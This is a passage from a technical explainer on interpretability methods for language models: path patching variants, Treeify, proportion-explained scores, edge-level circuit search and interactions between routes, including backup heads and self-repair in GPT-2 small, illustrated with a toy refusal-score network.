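In the small network above, the sum is exact. The source run raises the output by 4. Patching h₃ contributes 4, the illusory direction contributes another 4, and the direction perpendicular to both contributes −4. In an ordinary run, the last two always change together and cancel. If the approximation holds for GPT-2's MLP layer, the rest of the layer contributes about −55%, since the direction contributes 46.7% and the whole layer contributes −8%.

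Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the standard DAS training objective. It rewards larger effects, so the search favours directions whose effects are offset by parts of the state that the patch leaves unchanged. They tested this on the last internal state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input (the total effect). On a movie-review task, directions trained with the standard objective had 2.0 to 4.8 times the total effect in six small models. When they changed only the objective, so that it targeted the total effect instead of the largest possible one, the results came close to the total effect across fourteen models.

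Deeper inside the models, patching directions trained in the usual way had a larger effect than patching the whole state at most of the places tested. Some directions had an effect where patching the whole state had no significant effect, mostly because the patch changed where later attention heads attended. A route mapped with such directions could include places the signal never passes through.

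An excess can reflect a real signal. If a component carries a harm signal that raises the refusal score and a second signal that lowers it, the harm direction should have a larger effect than the whole component. Researchers can check for this by removing the part of the direction that does not affect later components, or by training again with an objective that does not reward size. If the effect remains after both changes, the evidence for a real signal is much stronger.

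## Path patching procedures and what each computes

Researchers who study routes in real language models mostly use path patching, a name that covers several procedures. All of them trace how a patched value in one part of the model affects the output through other parts. They differ in what, if anything, they hold fixed, so two path patching results can cover different sets of routes.

### From one head to another

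The name "path patching" comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small performs the names task of the earlier sections. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In one example, it has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so the task is usually called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the difference between the two logits is 3.56 on average.

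The base input is a sentence of this kind. The source input follows the same template but uses three unrelated names, so no name repeats and nothing singles one out as the answer. The researcher chooses a sender and a receiver. The sender is an attention head, and the receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the residual stream after the last layer. The procedure then takes four forward passes.

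1. Run the model on the source input and save its activations.
2. Run it on the base input and save its activations.
3. Run it on the base input again with the sender at its source value and every other head frozen at its base value. Recompute the MLPs and layer normalisation as usual, and record what would arrive at the receiver.
4. Run it on the base input once more, set the receiver to the recorded value, and let everything after it compute normally. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched run.

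Wang's team averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The procedure is a recursive interchange intervention because its last pass uses a value from a patched run. With W as the sender and R as the receiver, it is the same calculation that gave the target route's effect of 2 in the example network.

Wang and colleagues call a connection from sender to receiver direct if it passes through no other attention head. The third pass recomputes the MLPs, so a change in the sender can also reach the receiver through them. Two MLPs lie between a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 9, which makes four routes at a single token position. There are 12 MLPs, and therefore 4,096 routes, between a head in the first layer and the final residual stream.

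In the example network, let H be the sender and R the receiver, with the harmless request as the base input. If W is an attention head, the third pass freezes it at 0, so R becomes 1 and the final score is 1, which is the effect of H→R→Y alone. If W is an MLP, the third pass recomputes it, so R becomes 3 and the final score is 3, which also includes the effect of the target route.

The choice made sense for a study of attention heads, but MLPs matter for this task too. GPT-2 small could still do the task when any one MLP except the first was removed, but not when all the MLPs after the first were removed. An arrow between two heads in the published circuit therefore doesn't show whether an MLP transformed the signal on the way. Path patching as described more recently in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* freezes every component off the tested path, so it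 would give 1 in the example whether W is a head or an MLP.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) do not freeze any components. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, they patch the sender, let every later component respond, record the receiver's new output, and insert it in a clean run. They call this total-effect path patching. It would give 3 in the example network in both cases. They used it to link attention heads in models as large as Qwen3-30B-A3B, and note that their arrows show dependence between heads, not direct communication. They add that the receiver's own influence on the output limits the score, so pairs whose receiver strongly affects the output tend to rank highest.

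Wang and colleagues found their circuit by working backwards from the output. They first used the final residual stream as the receiver and found that patching any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply reduced the logit difference. These heads attend to the right name and copy it. They then used the queries of those three heads as receivers and identified four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer attention away from the repeated name. Further rounds led to earlier heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads.

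Each of these experiments measures one link together with everything that follows it. For example, the effect of a repetition-detecting head through the values of the heads in layers 7 and 8 includes every way those heads influence the output. The published diagram joins the links into long chains, but no experiment measured the effect of a whole chain.

This procedure also needs a separate pair of patched passes for every sender and receiver, which takes a lot of computation in larger models. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by first discarding heads that look irrelevant. Its pruning score multiplies the size of a head's weights by the difference between the head's inputs on the two prompts, so a head that behaves the same on both prompts scores close to zero. The search then covers only heads that this method or an ordinary pruning method keeps. This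 made the search 56% smaller on average and cut computation by 60% to 93%. *APP* still measures the effect between a sender and a receiver, and still leaves MLPs out of the search. Pruning may discard a head that matters. On GPT-2 small, the new pruning method alone kept about 86% of the heads in the path patching circuits when it matched those circuits' performance.

### Giving every route its own input

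Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised path patching to any set of complete routes from input to output, using an operation called Treeify. When one node's output feeds several others, Treeify copies that node and everything upstream of it so that each of the others has its own copy. It repeats this until no node feeds more than one other. Each copy of the input then belongs to exactly one route.

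In the example network, both R and Y use W, so W needs two copies. H feeds both copies as well as R, so H needs three. Call them h₁ for the target route H→W→R→Y, h₂ for H→R→Y and h₃ for H→W→Y. The copied network is

- R = 2h₁ + h₂
- W′ = h₃
- Y = R + W′ + R·W′

where W′ is the copy of W that feeds Y. If all three inputs are 0, the score is 0, and if all three are 1, it is 7, as in the original network. Setting only h₁ to 1 gives R = 2, W′ = 0 and a score of 2, which is the effect of the target route. No recursion is necessary, because in the copied network a choice of routes is just a choice of inputs.

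Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the copied network's output is exactly the one specified by a deterministic version of Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect. Subtracting the base output from it gives the effect. Because each node that takes input from a shared node gets its own copy of that node, the method can also exclude crossover routes that Pearl's choice of edges includes.

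Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, however, reverse Pearl's labels, which makes it easy to report the wrong number. A path-specific effect changes the routes of interest and holds the others at base. They instead hypothesize that certain routes are important. They leave these on the base input, which they call the reference, and give the unimportant routes the source input, which they call the counterfactual. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change. The routes they call unimportant therefore correspond to the routes of interest in Pearl's path-specific effect.

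When the harmful request is the base input, the harmless one is the source, and the hypothesis is that only the target route matters, the target route stays at 1 and the other two go to 0. The score falls from 7 to 2, and this change of 5 is the joint effect of the other two routes. To measure the effect of the target route from the same base, the hypothesis must be that it is the only route that doesn't matter. The score then falls from 7 to 3, a change of 4.

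### How much a set of routes explains

For a hypothesis about which routes matter, the average unexplained effect is the average difference between the model's normal output and its output with the unimportant routes patched. The average total effect is the same quantity with every route patched. The proportion explained is

1 − (average unexplained effect ÷ average total effect).

The measure of difference can be an absolute difference between two scores or a distance between two probability distributions. The results below are for the example network, with the harmful request as the base input and absolute differences in the refusal score as the measure.

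| Routes kept at base as important | Score | Unexplained effect | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7 | 0% |
| H→W→R→Y | 2 | 5 | 29% |
| H→W→R→Y and H→R→Y | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| H→W→R→Y and H→W→Y | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| All three | 7 | 0 | 100% |

When the harmless request is the base input, the hypothesis that only the target route matters explains 57% instead of 29%. Averaging over both directions gives 43%. A published percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used as the base.

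The proportion explained can also be negative. Suppose one route raises a score by 10 and a second lowers it by 9, for a total effect of 1. Keeping only the first route leaves an unexplained effect of 9, so the proportion is −800%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that almost any hypothesis appears to explain nearly everything if the model is usually confident and right, because giving it the wrong prompt then produces an enormous loss. They suggest using the loss of a uniform guess as the baseline instead. They also take differences for each pair of prompts before averaging, because errors in opposite directions would otherwise cancel.

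### The induction study

In their main test, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied the behaviour in the "Nathan" example, in which a later head, called an induction head, relies on an earlier head's record of the preceding token. They used a small model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. One head in the first layer attended to the previous token, and two in the second layer behaved like induction heads. They ran the model on the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts and measured its loss on the actual next token.

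The experiment kept all routes that bypass the two induction heads at base. A score of 0% means that a hypothesis does no better than claiming the induction heads don't matter. The first hypothesis was the standard account of induction, in which an induction head's query and value come straight from the token at the relevant position and its key comes only through the previous-token head. Tested separately, the claim about the value explained 64%, the claim about the query 49%, and the claim about the key about 53%. All three together explained only 28.2%.

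| Change to the set of important routes | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2% |
| Let every first-layer head pass on the one relevant token | 48.6% |
| Let queries and keys draw on the last three tokens | 55.2% |
| Let one induction head also recognise the token it would copy | 73.5% |

The first addition makes sense because several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so they pass on a transformed copy of the token there. The second allows for longer matches, in which the last two or three tokens repeat.

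The last addition came from looking at individual texts. The patched model did worse on names that had already appeared, such as "Newport" in a profile of a musician who had played two festivals there. One of the two heads seemed to copy tokens that tend to recur, whether or not the preceding token matched. On uncommon tokens that had appeared before, the third hypothesis left 54% of the total effect unexplained, compared with 24% on tokens where induction helps.

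Part of this rise was inevitable, because the researchers added routes after seeing where the previous set failed, and the set of all routes scores 100% by definition. The low starting figure is more informative, because it shows that a widely repeated account of a two-layer model, supported by attention patterns that look just as expected, covered less than a third of what the heads contributed. The study dates from 2023, and its results don't show how far similar accounts hold in current models.

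### The cost of copying

Although a transformer has many routes, software does not have to store every copy of a shared node, because copies that receive the same inputs have the same value. It can compute that value once and reuse it. In the example network, computing the target route's effect requires two values of W and one new value of R. A hypothesis takes a lot of computation to test when it treats routes differently at many nodes, because each node may then need a separate value for every combination of patched and unpatched inputs upstream.

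This saving depends on giving all the unimportant routes the same source prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues argue that this is also the better experiment. Suppose three components compute the same thing and a later node averages them. With one source prompt, the node receives a value that the prompt really produces, rather than the blend of three unrelated values it would receive from three different prompts. Or suppose one route carries a signal and another carries its negative. The two cancel if they share a source prompt, but with different prompts both appear to matter.

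### Combinations that no prompt produces

Using a single source prompt doesn't fully remove the problem, because the important routes still carry values from the base prompt. R is always 0 or 3 in an ordinary run, but isolating the target route makes it 2, and Y then receives R = 2 and W = 0. With the altered rule for Y in the previous section, the target route's effect was 4 instead of 2, entirely because of a term that is zero in every ordinary run.

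The calculation is correct in both cases, but an effect of this kind may depend on behaviour that the model never shows in use. If so, the effect is a poor guide to how the model normally produces a refusal.

One defense of using values from real prompts is that they disrupt the model less than zeros or averages do. Wang and colleagues found that setting heads to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, also prefer values from other prompts, citing the argument that both zeros and averages push a model too far from its possible states.

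Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared two kinds of intervention on GPT-2 small, using prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-" with different numbers. The model normally continues with another number 88.1% of the time. Giving one head in layer 5 an input containing random noise lowered this to 82.5%, while giving it an input with a different number left it at 88.0%. When all heads were patched at once, the rate was 26.9% with noise and 88.1% with a different number. The all-heads comparison is less informative, because patching every head from one real prompt is close to running that prompt. They caution that they can't say which intervention gives the more accurate picture without knowing the true mechanism.

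Another reply is to look at how the output changes. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) notes that removing a route can put a model in an unnatural state, so it replaces what the route carries with values from a donor prompt. The model's answers moved towards the donor's answer when the donor differed in the one quantity the route seemed to carry, but not when it differed in either of two others. A model that had merely broken down would be unlikely to change so specifically, so this is good evidence that the route carries that quantity. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, which could still depend on how later components respond to an unusual mixture of values from two prompts.

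The third pass of the original procedure records what the receiver gets, so researchers can look for such mixtures by comparing this value with those the receiver gets on ordinary prompts. R = 2 would be easy to spot in the example network, but an unusual combination is harder to recognise in a vector with hundreds of dimensions.

### Searching edge by edge

The meaning of "path patching" has since shifted. In their 2026 review, Barez and colleagues define it as replacing the value on a single edge and measuring the change in the output. This measures the edge's effect through every route that uses it.

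Testing edges one at a time makes automatic search possible. ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it temporarily gives one incoming edge its source value and measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. If they move by less than a chosen threshold, the edge keeps its source value for the rest of the search. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

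Whether an edge is kept depends on how much removing it changes the score, and that change depends on which edges are already gone. In the example network on a harmful request, removing W→R lowers the refusal score by 4, from 7 to 3. If W→Y is already gone, the score starts at 3, and removing W→R lowers it by only 2. Conmy and colleagues found in one case that the order of the tests changed their results. The final circuit is a set of edges, so it contains every route those edges can form, including routes that nobody tested separately.

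Each test needs another forward pass, so many researchers estimate the effects from gradients instead. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) estimates an edge's effect by multiplying the difference between its source and base values by the rate at which the output changes with that edge. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all edges.

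The estimate assumes that the rate is constant from the base value to the source value. On a harmless request in the example network, a small increase in W raises the score at a rate of 1 directly and 2 through R, so the estimate for the edge H→W is 3. The edge's true effect is 5, because the product R·W grows as both change. On a harmful request, the estimate is a drop of 8, while the true drop is 6.

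In a small four-layer model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between estimated and true effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about twice the true size. The method fails completely for any measure whose gradient is zero at the base input, including the distance measure that ACDC normally uses. Even so, it was better overall than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand, though the paper acknowledges that those circuits are imperfect.

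A common refinement, described in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs. Evidence on how well it works is mixed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which compared circuits of equal size in models with more than 160 million parameters, circuits from the refined gradient method recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while those from ACDC recovered 79% to 99%. But on another benchmark, a version of the gradient method did far better than exact edge patching on a Qwen-2.5 model. For a claim about a particular route, gradients are best used to find candidates, which researchers can then patch exactly.

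Most automatic methods also add up an edge's effects over all token positions, even though the same head at two positions lies on two different routes. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that large effects with opposite signs at different positions can then cancel, and that an edge with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, accounting for cancellation changed about 17% of the edges in the top 1%, while changing only the sample of prompts changed about 4%.

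Haklay and colleagues' method estimates each edge's effect separately at each position and includes the edges by which attention carries information between positions. To handle prompts of different lengths, they label stretches of text by role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject, and add up the effects within each stretch. The result is still an estimate for an edge rather than for a single route, but fewer routes share an edge at one position than across the whole prompt.

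Other methods score many components jointly. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) considers all edges at once to learn which to keep, and has been applied to a 13-billion-parameter model. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) learns which sets of components are worth testing together.

### Measuring a whole route

A few methods follow one route from start to end. In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) extend path patching to chains. To measure the effect along the chain A→B→C, they record how A alone changes B, insert that version of B, record how it changes C, and insert that version of C. A chain of length N takes N + 1 forward passes. They applied this method to a small transformer that learns made-up symbols and rules from a prompt, and traced a signal through two heads to the head that determines the answer.

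They use an average over prompts as the baseline and measure how often the last head attends to the right token. The results therefore show what reaches that head and cannot be compared directly with changes in the logits. Patching in averages can also create values that no run produces, as in the coin network.

Tang and colleagues run such tests in two modes. They test whether a direct input to the target is sufficient by averaging out all the other direct inputs, and whether it is necessary by averaging out only that input. For the target route in the example network, using the harmless value instead of an average, the sufficiency test gives a score of 2 out of 7 and the necessity test gives a loss of 4. Tang and colleagues needed the necessity test when several heads each supplied part of the information, because no single head was sufficient.

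Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, calculate the same kind of effect by passing a change from node to node. For the target route, starting from a harmless request:

1. H changes by 1.
2. W, given that change, changes by 1.
3. R, given only the change in W, changes by 2.
4. Y, given only the change in R, changes by 2.

This is exactly the path-specific effect. A second version of the method deletes the route's contribution instead of replacing it with values from a source prompt. The original path patching procedure and edge patching measure sets of routes that share edges, but Treeify already isolates single routes. Brunello and colleagues say that existing path patching techniques measure such sets, though they acknowledge that Treeify's definition agrees with theirs.

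The method's main addition is a search that starts at the logits and extends a partial route backwards only while its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a complete route has no larger effect than the part already found, which can fail. For example, if two routes enter the same node with effects of +5 and −5, the part they share has an effect of zero, so the search finds neither route.

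On the indirect-object task, the search recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the circuit found by hand but only 47.6% of its edges. On a public benchmark that measures the distance between a circuit's behaviour and the full model's, it scored 0.02 for GPT-2 small, level with the best methods. For Qwen-2.5 on the same task, it scored 0.57, not much better than the 0.72 of a random circuit. Brunello and colleagues suspect their search found too few edges in the larger model. The benchmark accepts only edge scores, so they had to give each edge the sum of the scores of its routes. The results therefore test the search and this conversion, and don't count against the calculation for a single route.

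Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, also look for whole routes, but they define a path's effect as a frequency. They first split each layer of GPT-2 small into a sum of parts. An MLP that receives a + x becomes one term for a, one for x, and a "compensation" term for the remainder. In the example network, the product R·W would be such a remainder. The paths they study exclude the compensation terms.

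They then run an ACDC-style search on many small groups of texts and on two altered versions of each text. One version is meant to capture the influence of other skills, and the other the influence of the last token alone. A path's effect is the share of samples in which it appears in the circuit for the original text but not in the circuit for either altered version. A path that appears reliably can therefore score highly even if it changes the output only slightly. Removing the several hundred paths associated with a skill nearly always changed the model's answer, while removing 500 random paths did so much less often. This suggests that the set matters as a whole, but it doesn't measure any one path's contribution.

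## Interaction between routes

Adding the target route H→W→R→Y to a run on the harmless request raises the refusal score by 2, but removing it from a run on the harmful request lowers the score by 4. The difference of 2 is interaction, the part of a joint effect that can't be assigned to any single route because each route's effect depends on the others.

Treeify's copied network, with inputs h₁ for the target route, h₂ for H→R→Y and h₃ for H→W→Y, shows where the 2 comes from. Multiplied out, its score is

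Y = 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + 2h₁h₃ + h₂h₃.

The first three terms are the separate effects of the routes, which are 2, 1 and 1. The term 2h₁h₃ adds to the score only when the target route and H→W→Y are both active, and h₂h₃ only when H→R→Y and H→W→Y are both active. Together these two terms add 3, the difference between the total effect of 7 and the separate effects' sum of 4. Removing the target route from the harmful run removes both 2h₁ and 2h₁h₃, so the score falls by 4.

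Measuring every route by removal still doesn't make the effects add up to the total effect. The three drops are 4, 2 and 4, and their sum of 10 counts each interaction twice.

### Pure and total indirect effects

The same arithmetic applies to a component and everything that bypasses it. For W, it takes four runs.

| | Rest of the network at harmless value | Rest of the network at harmful value |
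|---|---|---|
| W at harmless value | 0 | 1 |
| W at harmful value | 5 | 7 |

The table contains the effects from before: a pure indirect effect of 5, a total indirect effect of 7 − 1 = 6, and a direct effect of 1, known in full as the pure direct effect. In the earlier notation, the interaction is

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0)),

which is 7 − 5 − 1 + 0 = 1. Two identities hold for any component:

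- total effect = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction;
- total indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction.

They also hold when one route is compared with all the others together. For the target route, the total is 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, and removing the route lowers it by 2 + 2 = 4.

Counting the interaction as part of the indirect effect is a convention. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes the interaction as the change in the cause's own effect when the mediator moves. The rest of the network raises the score by 1 when W is 0 and by 2 when W is 1, so the extra 1 could equally count as direct. Robins and Greenland paired the pure direct effect with the total indirect effect, and *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) notes that the two add up to the total effect.

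The term "natural indirect effect" is easy to misread here because it has two meanings, and for W it could refer to 5 or 6. Unlike Pearl, *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) and two recent papers on language models, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* and *Slaying the Hydra*, use it for the total indirect effect.

Interpretability researchers call the two procedures denoising and noising. They call the prompt that produces the behaviour clean and the other corrupted, so for refusal the harmful request is the clean prompt. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run and gives the pure indirect effect. Noising puts a corrupted value into a clean run and gives the total indirect effect. Heimersheim and Nanda say denoising finds activations that are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising finds activations that are necessary to maintain it.

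Restoring a route and removing it can have very different effects, as two small networks show. In the first, the output is 1 if A and B are both active and 0 otherwise. Restoring A alone leaves the output at 0, while removing A alone lowers it from 1 to 0, so the interaction is +1. In the second, the output is 1 if either route is active. Restoring A alone raises the output from 0 to 1, while removing A alone leaves it at 1, so the interaction is −1. Someone who used only noising, which removes routes, would conclude that A is essential in the first network and irrelevant in the second.

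### What determines the size of the interaction

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* derives a formula for interaction in transformers. A component M writes to the residual stream alongside everything that bypasses it. Let δ_M be the change in M's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in the rest of the stream at that point. Let Ψ be the function that turns the stream at that point into the output score. In the four runs, the stream sits at the four corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B, and

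interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

Here H̄ is the matrix of Ψ's second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. Second derivatives describe how a slope changes, so the formula says how much the score's response to M changes as the bypass moves. It also gives an upper limit:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (the largest curvature of Ψ in the parallelogram).

The formula requires Ψ to be smooth. The paper shows that this holds for softmax, layer normalisation and common activation functions such as GELU.

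In the example network, substituting R = 2W + H into the score gives

Y = 3W + H + 2W² + W·H.

The only term that mixes W with the bypass is W·H. Its mixed second derivative is 1, and W and H each change by 1, so the interaction is 1, as before. The term 2W² is also curved, but only in W, so it adds nothing to the interaction. It is why the gradient estimate for the edge H→W was 3 instead of 5, so a gradient estimate can be wrong even when there is no interaction. The 2W² term does affect the upper limit on the interaction, which is about 4.2 here. Because this is only an upper limit, a large value doesn't show that the interaction is large, though a small value would rule that out.

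Interaction is zero if M has the same output on both prompts, or if nothing in the bypass changes. It is also zero if the effects of M and the bypass add throughout the parallelogram, as they do when everything downstream is linear there.

These conditions suggest that interaction is small when the two prompts are nearly the same. To test this, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* ranked all the attention heads in several models by pure indirect effect and again by total indirect effect. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

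| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, the two names exchanged | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing a range of years | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, new names throughout | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, new names throughout | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a range of years | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

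The agreement prompts differ in one word, which is singular in one and plural in the other. The most useful comparison is between the two versions of the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, because they differ only in the choice of second prompt. Even so, that choice changes more than distance, since new names also remove the repetition that the model relies on. The correlations also give every head equal weight, and many heads have almost no effect on these tasks, so some of the disagreement may come from how those heads are ordered. But the rankings also disagree near the top. The head ranked first in GPT-2 small by pure indirect effect ranks twelfth by total indirect effect.

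The interaction also depends on distance within single heads. When the experimenters gradually moved a head's patched value from one prompt's value to the other's, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. This held for six heads with different roles.

Test models can make interaction look rarer than it is. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer, so researchers know the right circuit in advance. It stores each variable in its own perpendicular part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects mostly add. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found no interaction above 0.00001 for any component or prompt pair. In the other 30, interaction was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. A circuit-finding method can therefore do well on these models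 without handling interaction.

### Heads that look important in only one direction

The indirect-object task in GPT-2 small has the best-understood set of heads, so it is a useful example of what the two measures miss. The figures below are average changes in the logit difference between the right and wrong names over 1,000 prompt pairs. The corrupted prompts use new names. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

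| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect | Total indirect effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the right name | +2.58 | +0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Copies the right name | +1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup for the copying heads | +0.48 | +0.11 | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | −0.02 | +1.21 | +1.24 |
| 5.5 | Helps to detect the repetition | +0.02 | +1.08 | +1.06 |
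| 10.7 | Lowers the score of the right name | −1.61 | −1.25 | +0.37 |

Restoring head 9.9 alone recovers a large part of the behaviour, but removing it has little effect when the other heads are working. Removing head 9.6 even improves the answer, so noising alone would suggest that this head, one of the main copying heads, is harmful. By contrast, restoring head 5.5 alone does almost nothing, because its contribution depends on other heads being active, but removing it from a working model lowers performance by more than 1 logit.

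Each ranking therefore misses a different group of heads. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, nine of which detect the repetition. All nine rank in the top 26 by total indirect effect, but only head 5.5 does by pure indirect effect. Four backup heads that behave much like the main copying heads rank between 4th and 12th by pure indirect effect, but between 15th and 128th by total indirect effect.

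### Interaction within a set of components

Researchers usually score heads one at a time and then remove a whole set. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that the loss from removing a set is

the sum of the members' total indirect effects + the sum of their cross-interactions,

with one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more members. Splitting each total indirect effect into its pure effect and its interaction gives a formula with three sums.

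The cross-interaction of two components is the loss from removing both minus the sum of the losses from removing each alone. In the harmful run of the example network, the loss is 6 when W is removed, 6 when R is removed and 7 when both are removed, so the cross-interaction is −5. It is negative because W acts mostly through R, so removing either one reduces the effect of removing the other. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million cross-interactions, too many to measure in practice.

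The sign of the cross-interaction indicates how components are connected. It is negative for all 36 pairs of one repetition-detecting head and one attention-steering head, as expected if the steering heads use the detecting heads' output. It is positive when components do overlapping work. On the task of completing a range of years, removing MLP 1 reduces performance by 0.374, removing MLP 2 reduces it by 0.517, and removing both reduces it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Earlier researchers described the first few MLPs in this circuit mainly as a chain, and the positive value shows that MLP 2 also partly compensates for MLP 1.

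Cross-interactions can make a larger removal less harmful than a smaller one. Removing the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. No single number describes the contribution of the other 118 heads, because it depends on whether the circuit is intact. Removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is present but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone, since they then push the output toward the wrong name.

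### Backup heads and self-repair

Negative interaction is common among the copying heads because GPT-2 small partly compensates when they are removed. Wang and colleagues found eight backup heads whose direct contribution to the answer became noticeable after the three main copying heads were removed. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* found it between whole attention layers during factual recall. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it for many individual heads in later layers, across several model families and on ordinary text, though the repair was incomplete. Self-repair is puzzling, as *The Hydra Effect* points out, because nobody removes layers from a model in normal use.

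*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) measured the compensation on the indirect-object task. Removing the three main copying heads reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

A two-component example shows why backups are hard to find. Let the score be

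Y = A + (1 − A)·B,

with A and B both equal to 1 in a normal run. Removing B changes nothing, because A already supplies the full score. Removing A changes nothing either, because B takes over. Removing both lowers the score from 1 to 0. The gradient with respect to B is also zero in the normal run, so B looks just like a component with no connection to the output. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and removal effect in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

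They measure each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. They prove that the change in a candidate's effect on the logits equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed heads, including those that involve several removed heads at once. The number of runs grows only linearly with the number of candidates, but the sum doesn't show which removed head a backup replaces.

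On the indirect-object task, this ranking places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The figure falls to about 40% when three other heads that cause similar damage are removed instead, so the growth is specific to the heads removed. Holding the eight top-ranked heads at their original values while the main heads are missing lowers performance by another 0.90 logits, compared with 0.03 for eight heads chosen only by their effect after the removal.

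The user must supply the main heads before running the method. It is also much less accurate on other sets of heads. Its ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on such sets, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

A negative interaction doesn't by itself show that a head is a backup for the copying heads. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* removed the three main copying heads and measured the backups again, using values from prompts with new names. Three of the four backups that most resemble the main heads had about the same effect as before, so their negative interaction must come from something other than the copying heads. The effect of head 10.2, whose own interaction is small, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from hurting the answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24).

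### Whether anything switches on

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that some later components, which they call counterweights, oppose an earlier signal all the time. Removing the signal only removes what they oppose. On their account, the term "backup" is misleading because it suggests that a component starts working when another fails.

They tested this by changing the signal gradually. In four models from different families, they found one or two neurons that carry just over half of the model's judgement of whether a statement is true or false. They then set these neurons to a series of doses, where +1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. For each later neuron or similar unit, they measured its contribution to the answer at each dose and fitted the line

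contribution = own part + γ × dose.

A negative γ means the unit contributes more as the signal weakens. Of the 81 units the signal could reach, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

If a component responds only after a failure, its response should stay flat and then rise. The measured responses were much smoother. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation at the two half-doses, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch. It is weaker evidence that the response is linear, because the half-doses lie between the fitted points, and Ahmad and colleagues report that a curve through the same three points predicted them better. Beyond −1, the responses level off.

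In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten circuit heads in layers 10 and 11 had linear responses, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, about seven times the next. This head normally pushes the output away from the correct name, but *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found that it pushes slightly towards it once the main copying heads are removed. Head 11.10 had a curved response, which became almost straight, with nearly four times the slope, when the experimenters controlled head 10.7 along with the copying heads. The curve came from mixing routes, because much of the copying heads' influence on head 11.10 had passed through head 10.7.

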